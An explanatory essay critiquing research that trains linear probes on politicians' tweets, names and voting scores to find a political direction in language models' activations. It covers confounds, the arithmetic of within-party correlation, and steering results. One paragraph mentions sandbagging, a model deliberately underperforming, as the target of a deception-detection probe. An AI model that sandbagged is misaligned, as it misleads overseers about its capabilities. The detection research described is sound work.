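# What a language-model probe learns when its labels come from politicians' speech

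## Probes, labels and the concepts that could be learned

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes internally while processing it. Researchers have used probes since the mid-2010s, at first to test whether neural networks represent grammar, and more recently to look for signs of truthfulness, deception and political leaning. A political probe needs training texts whose leaning is already known. Members of the US Congress are the obvious source, because their party and votes are public and they publish a great deal.

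In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model made by Meta, and trained a probe to tell the parties apart. The probe ranks a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. Tam extends her conclusions to chatbot users, writing that "a user's inferred partisan identity can be traced to particular model activations," although the training data contained only politicians' tweets.

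If a probe scores a user's messages about insulin prices as Democratic, the user may favor price controls. It is also possible that Democratic members tweet about drug prices more often than Republicans do, or that the user's complaint about "corporate greed" resembles a Democratic press release. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Tam lists this problem among her limitations, writing that the direction her probe found is "whatever separates the tweets" of the two parties' members and may not match other notions of partisanship. She adds that pushing the model along this direction changes its output in partisan ways, which suggests that the direction is more than a statistical artifact. That may well be right, but it doesn't establish which aspect of partisanship the direction encodes. The calculation also returns a score for any text, political or not. *The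 Neutral Mask* (2026) used the same direction to assign a "partisan score" to 84 short prompts, one of which begins "The best way to cook a steak is".

### From activations to a score

Llama 3.1 8B cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through 32 layers. At every layer each token has an activation, a vector of 4,096 numbers. For each tweet Tam kept the activation at the last token, by which point the model has taken in the whole text. Call that vector h. A linear probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight and adds up the results:

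s = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

The weight vector w is the probe direction and s is the probe's score. Moving an activation along w raises the score, while moving it at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. Because the probe reduces 4,096 numbers to one, two texts can get the same score for quite different reasons.

Researchers find w in one of two ways. Where the label is a category, such as party, they usually fit a logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability:

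P(Republican | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The fitting procedure picks w and the constant b so that the recorded party labels come out as probable as possible. Where the label is a graded number y, ridge regression is the common choice. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used it to predict lawmakers' voting scores. It minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights:

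Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

This problem has an exact solution, w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the activations and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty matters because activations have so many entries. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a ridge probe for politically sensitive prompts, fitted to 48 prompts whose activations have up to several thousand entries each. When there are more entries than training texts, some weight vector will almost always separate the texts perfectly, whatever the labels mean. The paper therefore treats the probe's training accuracy as a fact about only those 48 prompts. As a check, it trains the same kind of probe on non-political pairs, such as food and technology. If those probes do as well, high accuracy on the political prompts is not evidence of anything specifically political.

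The usual protection is cross-validation. The researcher divides the data into parts, or folds, trains the probe on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has been the test. Tam used five folds. Kim and colleagues split the lawmakers into two folds, so they always tested the probe on lawmakers whose scores it hadn't been trained on. Both tests covered only members of Congress. Cross-validation estimates how a probe will do on more data of the same kind, so these results don't show how well the probes would work on chatbot conversations.

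Two-party probes are usually evaluated by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican text scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so a probe trained on tweets could rank chatbot users fairly well and still put all of them on the Republican side of its threshold, because chat messages occupy a different region of activation space. Labeling individual users therefore also requires a threshold that works on chat messages.

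Even on the right population, a probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that a probe's performance depends on the probing dataset as well as the model, and that success establishes a correlation between activations and labels.

### What the labels record

Party membership is the simpler of the two usual labels. Each tweet is labeled with its author's party, so every tweet by Senator Rand Paul counts as Republican, including the "Happy Festivus" he posts each December, a reference to a holiday from a television comedy. Tam gives this as an example of a tweet without partisan content. Such oddities mostly average out over 190,000 tweets, but the fitting procedure will use any average difference between the parties, whether or not it relates to policy.

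The other usual label is DW-NOMINATE, a score from about −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed from recorded votes. It is also assigned to the author, but it distinguishes between members of the same party. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2009), in *X-Politics*, explain the idea with a road atlas. If two senators both vote on 500 roll calls and disagree on 200, their disagreement score is 0.40. The scores for all pairs form a table like an atlas's table of driving distances, from which one can redraw the map.

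NOMINATE itself works directly from the votes instead of the distances. It assumes that every lawmaker has a most preferred position, called an ideal point, and likes outcomes less the further they are from it. In *NOMINATE and American Political History*, Everson, Valelly and Wiseman give the example of a moderate hawk who wants $300 billion for defense, would be unhappy with $250 billion, and thinks $400 billion foolish. Each roll call has a cutting line that divides the map into predicted yeas and predicted nays. Lawmakers on the line are equally likely to vote either way, and those further from it are more likely to vote as predicted. The program places lawmakers and lines to make the votes actually cast as probable as possible, leaving out roll calls where the minority is under 2.5 percent.

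A close relative of the model has a compact form, which Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, take as their starting point:

P(yea) = Λ(β(x − α))

Here x is the lawmaker's ideal point, α is the cutting point of the roll call, β measures how sharply the vote divides left from right, and Λ is the S-shaped function from logistic regression. If β = 4 and α = 0, for example, a lawmaker at 0 votes yea half the time and a lawmaker at 0.5 votes yea 88 percent of the time.

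The scores are computed from a table of yeas and nays. According to *About the project* on Voteview, the site that publishes them, legislators' closeness on the resulting map "shows how similar their voting records are". Reading the main axis as liberal to conservative is an interpretation, though a well-supported one for Congress. McCarty and colleagues report that a single dimension accounts for about 93 percent of voting choices in the Congress that began in 2007. This does not show that belief alone produced the votes. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?*, part of the documentation for a program that computes the scores, lists party pressure and constituents' demands alongside ideology as likely influences.

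Party pressure is the best measured of these. In *Unbundling Polarization*, Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2020) used whip counts from the House of Representatives, the private polls in which party leaders ask their own members how they intend to vote. They compared these answers with the later floor votes to estimate members' positions before party leaders pressured them. For 1977 to 1986, they attribute between 34 and 44 percent of the gap between the parties in DW-NOMINATE to party discipline. The estimate depends on members being honest with their whips, which the economists defend on the ground that members and whips deal with each other constantly. *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization* (2020), by the same three economists, uses a different model and attributes around 65 percent of polarization in roll-call voting in 2018 to party discipline.

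Politicians who change party offer a second kind of evidence. Shor (2026), in *Out of Step, Out of Party*, assembled 528 cases from state legislatures and found that those who crossed between the major parties moved by about 0.60 on a common voting scale, two-fifths of the typical distance between party medians. Some may also have changed their minds, so party pressure may not explain the whole shift. NOMINATE's developers had drawn a similar conclusion about the House much earlier. In *The Hunt for Party Discipline in Congress*, McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2001) found from party switchers that discipline affects the location of the ideal point itself, the number a probe would take as its label.

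Votes also depend on the agenda, since lawmakers can only vote on what reaches the floor. Canen and colleagues estimate that nine of every 100 issues the majority could have taken up never came to a vote. Seven were not worth pursuing for the leadership, and leaders dropped two more after a whip count. A change in a score from one decade to the next may therefore reflect a change in the issues put to a vote. Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder (2022), in *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress*, turned to surveys of candidates because surveys can hold the policy agenda constant.

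A smaller distortion comes from members who vote against their party because a bill does not go far enough. In 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib were the only Democrats to join nearly all Republicans in opposing an emergency spending bill for the border. Lewis (2026) explains in *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* that NOMINATE treats such a vote as conservative and shifts the four toward the Republicans. Fowler and Lewis found that a standard model ranked the six members of the progressive "Squad" between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House of 2021–22. After they allowed for protest votes, all six ranked among the seven most liberal. The effect is weaker in NOMINATE than in the model they adjusted, and they consider it modest for most research. But it is also present in the Congress of 2019–21, from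 which Kim and colleagues took their labels.

### Four things a probe could pick up

Party and voting score are label proxies, which are easily obtained labels used in place of the concept a researcher wants to study. A probe that predicts them well could have learned any of at least four concepts.

Ideology here means a person's positions on policy issues and how consistent those positions are with one another. They are less consistent among the general public than among politicians. Party rhetoric is the stock of phrases, attacks and defenses that members of a party share, whatever their private views. Topic salience is the choice of issues to talk about, regardless of the side taken on them. Campaign style is the form and tone of a text, including slogans, hashtags, invitations to rallies and thanks to volunteers. Each invented pair below changes one of these four and keeps the other three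 as constant as possible.

| What changes | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Congress should raise the federal minimum wage. | Congress should not raise the federal minimum wage. |
| Party rhetoric | Congress should raise the minimum wage, and Republicans are blocking it. | Congress should raise the minimum wage, and Democrats are blocking it. |
| Topic salience | Congress should raise the federal minimum wage. | Congress should admit more refugees. |
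| Campaign style | Congress should raise the federal minimum wage. | Raise the wage! Rally with us Saturday! #RaiseTheWage |

Politicians seldom write in such clean contrasts. A Republican's tweet attacking a Democratic president over the border, with a hashtag, changes all four at once, and training a probe on thousands of such tweets does little to make it separate them. Chatbot users can easily separate them by naming a party without stating a view, or by stating a view without naming a party. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separately varies whether a simulated user discloses a political identity and whether the user states an opinion.

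### A simple model of the mixture

Suppose that every text has four measurable quantities: the conservatism of its position, a mark of party status, its topic and its style. Party status is whether the author's party is in government or in opposition. It serves here as a proxy for party rhetoric because it largely determines which party attacks and which defends. The Republican average on quantity k exceeds the Democratic average by gₖ. Within each party, texts vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

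A probe gives quantity k the weight wₖ. The two parties' average scores then differ by Σwₖgₖ, and scores within a party have a standard deviation of √(Σwₖ²). The separation between the parties is the difference in averages divided by this standard deviation. It is largest, at √(Σgₖ²), when each weight is proportional to the gap gₖ. If scores within each party follow a bell curve, AUC = Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best weights depend only on the gaps, so a gap in style is weighted by the same rule as a gap in belief, whatever concept the researcher had in mind.

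The following numbers are invented. The weights equal the gaps in Congress, and the probe keeps them when it moves to ordinary users.

| Quantity | Gap in Congress (= weight) | Weight × gap, Congress | Gap among users | Weight × gap, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue position | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Party status | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Style | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
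| Sum | | 3.00 | | 0.60 |

Dividing each sum by √3, the spread of the scores, gives a separation of 1.73 in Congress and 0.35 among users, so the AUC falls from about 0.89 to about 0.60. The probe appears excellent in Congress, though issue position accounts for only about a fifth of the difference between the parties' scores. The AUC understates the problem for a single user. A message's score rises by 0.8 if its position is one standard deviation more conservative, and by 1.0 if its topics are one standard deviation closer to Republican ones, even if its author takes the liberal side.

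The AUC drops to 0.60 for two reasons. A new probe with the best weights for the invented users would reach a separation of 0.54 and an AUC of about 0.65, so most of the drop occurs because these users differ less than politicians do, which retraining cannot fix. The rest occurs because the current weights suit Congress, and retraining could recover that part.

In real activations from congressional speech, the four quantities are surely correlated within each party as well as between parties, so the best weights also depend on those correlations (w ∝ Σ⁻¹g, where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the scatter). Position could get a small weight merely because topic already predicts it.

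Outside politics, poor transfer can come more from a probe's weights than from information missing in the activations. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios, using the same Llama model as Tam, and tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Its AUC was 0.61, against 0.87 for a probe trained on the sandbagging cases themselves, so the activations contained information that the first probe's weights did not use well. When they used labeled sandbagging cases to choose about 14 directions in the activations, but still fitted the weights on role-playing alone, the AUC rose to 0.83. They suggest that ordinary probes mix general features of deception with surface cues specific to one dataset. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), by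 contrast, probes for whether a model's answer is correct pointed in dissimilar directions when trained on different tasks, and combining several of them did not produce one that transferred reliably.

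## Probes trained on lawmakers' voting scores

Kim and colleagues trained their probes using prompts that named politicians, with no text written by the politicians themselves. They gave each language model 552 prompts, one for every person who sat in the 116th Congress (2019–21) and one for the president. Each prompt asked the model to "Generate a statement by [NAME], a politician in the United States" and began the answer with "In 2019, [NAME] said that". They recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it generated any of the statement, and used the lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score as the label. Because the prompts differ only in the name, the probes can only pick up what the model associates with that name.

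Kim and colleagues used the output of single attention heads, components that gather information from earlier tokens, instead of a whole layer's activation. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and each head outputs a vector of 128 numbers. They fitted a separate ridge probe to each of the 1,024 heads. They did the same for Mistral-7b-instruct and for Vicuna-7b, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and found a similar pattern in Google's smaller Gemma-2-2b.

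They measure success by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe ranks the lawmakers in the same order as their voting scores and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table gives their main results. Every row except the last is for lawmakers outside the training fold.

| Rank correlation | Llama 2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Best single head, non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
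| Average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Average of the 512 best heads | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.863 |
| Best head, scores shuffled among lawmakers | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| Best head, scores replaced by sin(10y) | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.558 |
| Best head, scores cubed | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.860 |
| News outlets, 32 best heads, no retraining | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

Non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones, which supports the claim that the information lies along a direction. The best heads are mostly in the middle layers, but averaging half of all the heads gives roughly the same correlation as the best one, so the information is not confined to a few heads. The 0.15 correlation for shuffled scores is about what chance would produce, because it is the best of 1,024 heads. With 276 lawmakers in each test fold, chance correlations averaged over two folds have a standard deviation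 of about 0.04, and the largest of a thousand such values should be roughly 0.14.

### How much of the correlation party explains

A model given only each lawmaker's party could produce much of this ranking. Computing the correlation separately among Democrats and among Republicans would help show whether the probe also captures differences within each party. Kim and colleagues don't report these correlations in the paper or its appendices, although their data and code are public. The calculation below, which is not theirs, makes a rough estimate from the overall correlation and some simplifying assumptions.

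Suppose that the two parties are equal in size, that every Republican's voting score lies above every Democrat's, and that the probe also puts every Republican above every Democrat. The ranks 1 to N have a variance of about N²/12. The parties' average ranks lie N/2 apart, which contributes (N/4)² = N²/16, or three quarters of the variance. The remaining quarter comes from differences within parties. The same split applies to the true ranks and to the predicted ones, so

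ρ = 0.75 + 0.25 r

where ρ is the overall rank correlation and r is the rank correlation within parties. A probe that recognized everyone's party and otherwise ordered the members at random would get 0.75.

The best single heads then imply within-party correlations of 0.42 for Llama 2, 0.38 for Mistral and 0.44 for Vicuna. The 32-head averages imply 0.48, 0.46 and 0.54. On these assumptions, the activations carry some information about which lawmakers are moderate, but much less than 0.85 suggests. A correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 17 percent of the variance in rank within a party.

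The assumption that the parties are equal in size hardly matters, since a 53 to 47 split changes 0.75 only to 0.747. The assumption of perfect sorting matters more. If the gap between the parties' average predicted ranks were 10 percent smaller than under perfect sorting, an overall correlation of 0.854 would imply a within-party correlation of 0.57. The true within-party correlation for Llama 2's best head could therefore be well above 0.42, but it would have to be measured directly to know.

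The party label alone is a tougher comparison than the earlier example because it avoids the noise added by random ordering. Scoring every Democrat 0 and every Republican 1 ties all members of a party, so they share their average rank. The correlation with the voting scores is then √0.75, or about 0.866, which is higher than any of the three best single heads achieved. Mistral's 32-head average falls just short of this figure, and the other two models' averages exceed it by 0.004 and 0.019.

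The share of variance explained, R², leads to the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues report values of 0.82 to 0.83 for the best heads. In recent Congresses, the party averages are roughly 0.9 apart on the DW-NOMINATE scale, and members vary around them with a standard deviation of roughly 0.15. With those figures, party membership alone gives an R² of 0.90.

The controls tested whether a linear probe could fit any labels at all, not whether it had learned more than party. The probes failed on shuffled scores, so they could not fit arbitrary labels. But shuffling scores among all lawmakers destroys the link with party along with everything else, and cubing the scores leaves their order unchanged. The sine transformation, sin(10y), scrambles the order but keeps information about party. It turns a typical Democratic score of −0.4 into 0.76 and a typical Republican score of 0.5 into −0.96, which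 may be why the probes still reached about 0.55 on it. Shuffling the scores only within each party would be more informative. By the arithmetic above, the correlation should then fall to about 0.75, and the size of the drop would show how much the probe had learned beyond party.

### Names, memory and reputation

Kim and colleagues raise the objection that the models may have memorized the scores, which are easy to find online. Recalling exact scores is perhaps the least worrying version of this problem. A model could more easily have learned from news stories and encyclopedia articles that a name belongs to a Republican, or to a Democrat who often breaks with the party, and most of the ranking would follow from that.

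As a control, Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, asked the models only to reverse the characters in a politician's name. Probes trained on those activations still predicted voting scores, with best-head correlations of 0.771 for Llama 2, 0.682 for Llama 3.1 and 0.692 for Qwen 2.5. With the original prompt, the correlations were 0.854, 0.881 and 0.833. Most of the signal is thus present as soon as the model processes the name, without any request to imitate a politician. In the control, Llama 2's correlation is close to the 0.75 that party recognition alone would give, and the other two are below it. The original prompt clearly raises the correlations, but the increase could reflect finer knowledge of a member's views or just more reliable recall of party.

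Members whose votes and reputations diverge would help show which of the two a probe has learned. For example, Ilhan Omar's protest votes pull her voting score toward the center. A probe that picks up reputation should place her further left than the score it was trained on.

In reply to the memorization objection, Kim and colleagues argue that the probes also work on inputs other than lawmakers' names. They had the models write essays on issues such as immigration and abortion and computed the probe's score at every token. In an essay by Mistral, the probe on one of the model's best attention heads gave liberal scores to a passage about a woman's right to decide about her own body and conservative scores to one that called abortion "the intentional termination of a human life". A probe that had only matched names to scores should not do this. But these are selected examples, and Kim and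 colleagues leave a systematic evaluation to later work.

Both example passages report other people's views. The essay attributes one view to "pro-choice advocates" and the other to "pro-life advocates", and endorses neither at that point. The score still changed as the essay moved from one side's argument to the other's, so a probe used to score users might give someone who fairly summarized an opponent's case the opponent's score. The passages also use the vocabulary of the two camps, so they don't show whether the probe responds to the positions or to the words.

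A score of zero on an essay also doesn't necessarily mean the essay is politically neutral, even if zero marks the middle of Congress. Across 90 essays per model, the average token score was slightly conservative for all three models (0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama 2 and 0.048 for Vicuna). But when the models wrote short statements of belief on the same nine issues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as the rater, rated the statements liberal on average. The two results may be compatible, because the prompts differed.

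### News outlets and foreign parties

The more systematic test used 400 popular American news outlets. Kim and colleagues asked for a statement from a news source, began the answer with "[OUTLET] reported that", and applied the lawmaker probes without retraining them. They compared the results with scores from Ad Fontes Media. At that company, panels of at least three analysts, one each from the left, center and right, rate articles, and the ratings are averaged by outlet. The correlations ranged from 0.720 to 0.798, which is strong evidence against plain memorization, since news outlets have no voting scores to memorize.

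The probe's results on news outlets are weaker evidence that it measures ideology in general. People professionally engaged in politics run these outlets, so slant is also an elite concept in this sense. The public reputation of Fox News or MSNBC depends heavily on which party it favors, and the prompt again includes a name with a known reputation. If the models associate both Fox News and Republican lawmakers with the Republican side, the probe will transfer even if it has learned nothing about policy. A test on articles with the outlet's name removed would be closer to how people use such probes on text, but it still wouldn't show how the probe scores people who don't write about politics for a living.

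The probes performed less consistently outside the United States. Kim and colleagues prompted Llama 2 for a lawmaker from each of 411 foreign political parties and compared the probes' scores with left–right positions from the Manifesto Project, which codes party platforms. The overall correlation was 0.531. It was 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. Those four countries are all English-speaking, have politics fairly similar to the American left–right contest, and have few parties to rank.

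Nourji trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999–2004, using left–right scores that political scientists had estimated from its roll calls in the same way as NOMINATE. The best heads reached 0.415 for Llama 2, 0.667 for Llama 3.1 and 0.458 for Qwen 2.5. A likely reason for the drop, which Nourji also suggests, is that English-language training text contains little about most of these politicians, and a probe that depends on names is limited by what the model has learned about the people named. The age of the data does not explain the drop, because probes for the US Congresses of the same years reached between 0.798 and 0.874. The larger number of parties does not explain it either. With G equal groups that don't overlap, knowing each member's group and the order of the groups gives a rank correlation of 1 − 1/G², which rises with G.

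Nourji also ranked all heads by their probes' performance in each setting and correlated the rankings, to test whether the same heads matter in both. The correlation was 0.85 to 0.92 between the 116th Congress and the European Parliament, and 0.48 to 0.62 between either of them and the name-reversal control. Nourji interprets this as partly shared structure for political ideology. But the two political conditions used almost the same prompt, while the control used a quite different one, so some heads may rank highly in both political conditions because they carry facts about a named person in that kind of sentence. Probing for a non-political fact, such as the politician's age, with the original prompt would test this. Even if the same heads matter in both settings, the probes may have learned different directions, because two probes can give quite different weights to the same 128 numbers.

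### What changes when the direction is used for steering

Kim and colleagues also added the probes' weight vectors to the activations while the models generated text. They replaced each chosen head's activation x with x + ασw, where w is the probe direction, σ is an estimate of the spread of the head's activations, and α sets the strength. Negative values of α should push the text to the left and positive values to the right. They generated 1,134 short essays on nine issues and had GPT-4o rate their political slant. In an earlier check on 21 essays, GPT-4o's ratings had agreed closely with the average of ten human raters, some from each party and some from neither. The correlation between α and the rated slant reached 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. When α was above 30 or below −30, fewer than 40 percent of the texts were coherent.

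Steering along the direction can change a stated position. When steered right, Llama 2 wrote that marriage should be between a man and a woman, which it did not write otherwise. It supported the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law promoting nuclear power, whether steered left or right, but its reasons changed. When steered left, it wrote about the climate and marginalized communities, and when steered right, about dependence on Russia and China. In the previous section's terms, this is a change of topic and rhetoric more than of ideology. Steering left also made the essays on gun control and climate change much longer.

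In their conference talk, Kim and colleagues asked whether the model memorizes or simulates political perspectives. They tested it on the ADVANCE Act and the 2023 strike by American auto workers, which both took place after Llama 2's training data ends, and supplied neutral summaries of each. Steering still changed the slant of the essays, with correlations of 0.479 and 0.470 over 21 essays each. The model cannot have memorized partisan reactions to these events, so it must have applied more general associations to them. Those associations could just as easily concern unions and foreign rivals as a left–right scale.

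Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tried the same kind of direction on other tasks, with Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In one task, the models judged whether 240 statements, which GPT-4o-mini had written in the role of 40 lawmakers, leaned liberal or conservative. When Zhang steered Llama 2 to the left, it labeled more of the statements conservative, as if its own center had moved. The correlation between steering strength and the average label lay between −0.72 and −0.99, depending on the number of attention heads steered. For Llama 3.1 it ranged from 0.94 to −0.55, so changing the number of heads could reverse the effect. Each correlation is based on only seven averages, one for each steering strength α, so a value near 1 or −1 shows a steady trend but gives little indication of its size.

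Simulated votes were harder to steer. When told to answer as a liberal, all three models chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump almost regardless of steering. When Llama 2 was told to answer as a conservative, steering it to the right made it more likely to choose Biden. Zhang suggests that candidate choice depends on something other than the probed direction, or that safety training interferes. Vote choice is a basic partisan act, but a direction trained on party-line voting did not reliably control it.

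In a master's thesis, Zhang (2026) used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to score images along a direction learned from lawmakers' names. Across 550 official portraits, a portrait's average score correlated with the member's DW-NOMINATE score at 0.54. For 1,367 pictures that members had posted on Twitter, with scores averaged by member, the correlation was 0.58. Among 25,000 stock photographs, those of cowboys, cattle and gas stations scored as conservative, while Pride imagery, city crowds and public transport scored as liberal.

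Zhang acknowledges that the direction "likely mixes ideological content with elite recognition and partisan categorization", but argues that its wide transfer strengthens the case for a single political dimension linking them. The evidence favors some shared dimension, but the case for calling it ideology is weaker. A photograph of cattle contains no policy position, and a portrait shows age, sex and race, all of which differ between the parties in Congress, even if the model does not recognize the face. The more kinds of input the direction responds to, the less one can infer from a high score about any particular one of them.

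### One axis for several kinds of opinion

Even a probe that responded only to policy positions would have to combine them into one number. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, pointing out that France's National Front, usually described as far right, supported left-leaning economic policies. They use four axes instead: equality against markets in economics, global against national in foreign affairs, liberty against authority in civil matters, and progress against tradition in society. They had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about each of 970 news headlines, and trained separate probes for the four axes on eight open-weight models. The linear probes had an average accuracy between 92 and 96 percent, using the best layer for each.

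A probe trained on all the statements together, with only "left" and "right" as labels, also did well on held-out statements of the same kind. It did worse on statements based on two political questionnaires, where the four separate probes stayed accurate. Hu and colleagues also found that in layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing concept, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28 the correlation had fallen to −0.17. Both numbers come from the least accurate of the three methods they tried, which finds directions without using the left and right labels directly, so the 0.85 may overstate how much the two concepts overlap in layer 8.

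Hu and colleagues criticize Kim and colleagues' probe for using a single axis, but the single-axis probe they tested was one they trained on their own set of statements. Their four axes also cover different topics, such as taxes for economics and guns for civil matters, so part of each probe's advantage may come from its narrower range of subjects. Their objection to a single axis still applies especially to voting scores, because lawmakers' positions on different issues are so closely correlated.

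Suppose a probe computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is a person's economic conservatism and x₂ is their social conservatism. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal for every member of Congress, the training data determine the sum of the weights but hardly the individual weights. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 fit about as well as 0.3 and 0.7. For a voter who wants higher taxes on the rich and a ban on abortion, with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, the first pair gives a score of −0.4 and the second gives +0.4, so the first probe would classify the voter as liberal and the second as conservative. Both probes would rank the members of Congress almost identically, so cross-validation on lawmakers could not distinguish them.

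## Probes trained on congressional tweets

Tam trained her probe on what politicians write, whereas Kim and colleagues' probes depended on what a language model associates with a politician's name. She did this because a voting score places a lawmaker on a scale but carries no information about how partisans talk, and a language model produces text, not votes. That is a good reason if the aim is to find what makes generated text sound partisan, but it also makes her probe more likely to learn party rhetoric than ideology. Party labels ignore policy differences within a party, while any phrase that only one party uses helps the probe predict the label.

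### The tweets and the layers

Tam downloaded her data from Hugging Face, where a user named Jacobvs had posted it as *PoliticalTweets*. The tweets date from September 2016 to February 2023 and are labeled with their authors' handles and parties. The dataset's page gives a license but no account of how Jacobvs collected the tweets. They seem to come from at least two sources that prepared the text differently. Many senators' tweets from 2021 are missing their digits and apostrophes, while Representative David Valadao's tweets from 2022 break off mid-sentence with an ellipsis. If the mix of parties differs between the sources, a probe could use these differences in the text to guess the party. Tam doesn't report the mix in each source or mention cleaning the text.

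She trained a separate logistic regression on the last-token activations of each layer. The table gives the cross-validated results.

| Layer | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 | just above 0.92 |
| 18 | 0.935 |
| Last | 0.945 |

Tam concludes that the first layers capture little beyond surface vocabulary and that an abstract representation of politics forms in later layers. Her use of the last token's activation may exaggerate this pattern. In the first layers, that activation mostly reflects the token itself, because information from earlier words reaches it only gradually. Many of the tweets end in a shortened link, so the last token is often a piece of a random string. A low AUC in layer 2 therefore doesn't show that a tweet's vocabulary predicts party poorly. Averaging the activations over all tokens would be a better test.

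Simpler models can predict lawmakers' party or ideology well from their words alone. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) describes a regression that predicts lawmakers' DW-NOMINATE scores from how often their speeches contain certain pairs of adjacent words. On held-out congressional data, its predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.849. *distilbert-political-tweets*, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, classifies senators' tweets from 2021 by party with 90.8 percent accuracy. Neither result is directly comparable with Tam's, because the first model combines many speeches by each lawmaker and the second covers one chamber in one year. A word-count classifier trained on the same tweets as Tam's probe would show how much the language model's processing adds, but Tam doesn't report one.

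Tam chose layer 18 for her other experiments. The last layer has the highest AUC, but a change made there cannot affect any later layers, and at layer 14 the representation has only begun to stabilize. When she projects all the tweets onto the layer-18 direction, the AUC is 0.945, the figure in her abstract. The cross-validated AUC of 0.935 is a better estimate for new tweets. *The Neutral Mask*, her follow-up, reports average scores of −0.086 for Democratic tweets and 0.080 for Republican tweets, with standard deviations of 0.073 and 0.097. The averages are nearly two standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 1.94).

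Tam doesn't say whether she kept each politician's tweets in a single fold. If she didn't, she tested the probe mostly on politicians whose tweets were also in its training data, and it could have learned their districts and favorite causes along with their party. She also reports that from layer 14 onward the directions from different folds are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of around 0.90 or more. They should be similar, because any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their tweets. Their similarity doesn't show that other politicians, or other years, would yield the same direction.

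### Why the model does worse when simply asked

Tam also showed the model one tweet at a time and asked for the author's party. The model was right 64.4 percent of the time. This accuracy can't be compared directly with the probe's AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff between the parties. If the probe's scores for the two parties followed bell curves of equal width, its AUC would correspond to an accuracy of roughly 85 percent at the best cutoff, about 20 points higher than the model's.

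Tam attributes part of the gap between accuracy and AUC to tweets with no partisan content, which lower accuracy more than AUC. Suppose the parties are equal in size, a fraction q of each party's tweets carries no information about party, and the rest are perfectly separable. The best possible accuracy is then 1 − q/2. Ranking a Republican tweet against a Democratic one is left to chance only if both are uninformative, so the best possible AUC is 1 − q²/2. To explain the accuracy of 64.4 percent, q would have to be 0.71, but then the AUC could not exceed 0.75. The AUC of 0.935 requires q to be 0.36 or less, so uninformative tweets can account for an error rate of at most 18 percent, about half of the model's 35.6 percent.

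Tam attributes the rest to the model encoding more about partisanship than it reports. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) cites some precedent for this, in research where models' internal activations encoded the correct answer to a factual question even when the models answered it wrongly. But Tam's probe also had the advantage of learning from about 150,000 labeled tweets in each fold, while the model answered without any examples. Suppose a tweet mentions California's Central Valley. The model may represent the place without linking it to either party, but the probe can still learn from the labels that one Republican, Valadao, mentions it constantly. The link to a party then comes from the probe's training data. A fairer comparison would be with a model that had also seen labeled tweets.

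### The difference between the parties' averages

Tam also tried a simpler direction, the average Republican activation minus the average Democratic one. At layer 18 its AUC was only 0.715, compared with 0.945 for the trained probe. She infers that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. That may be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because the trained probe is also a single direction. It can do better just by accounting for how activations vary within each party.

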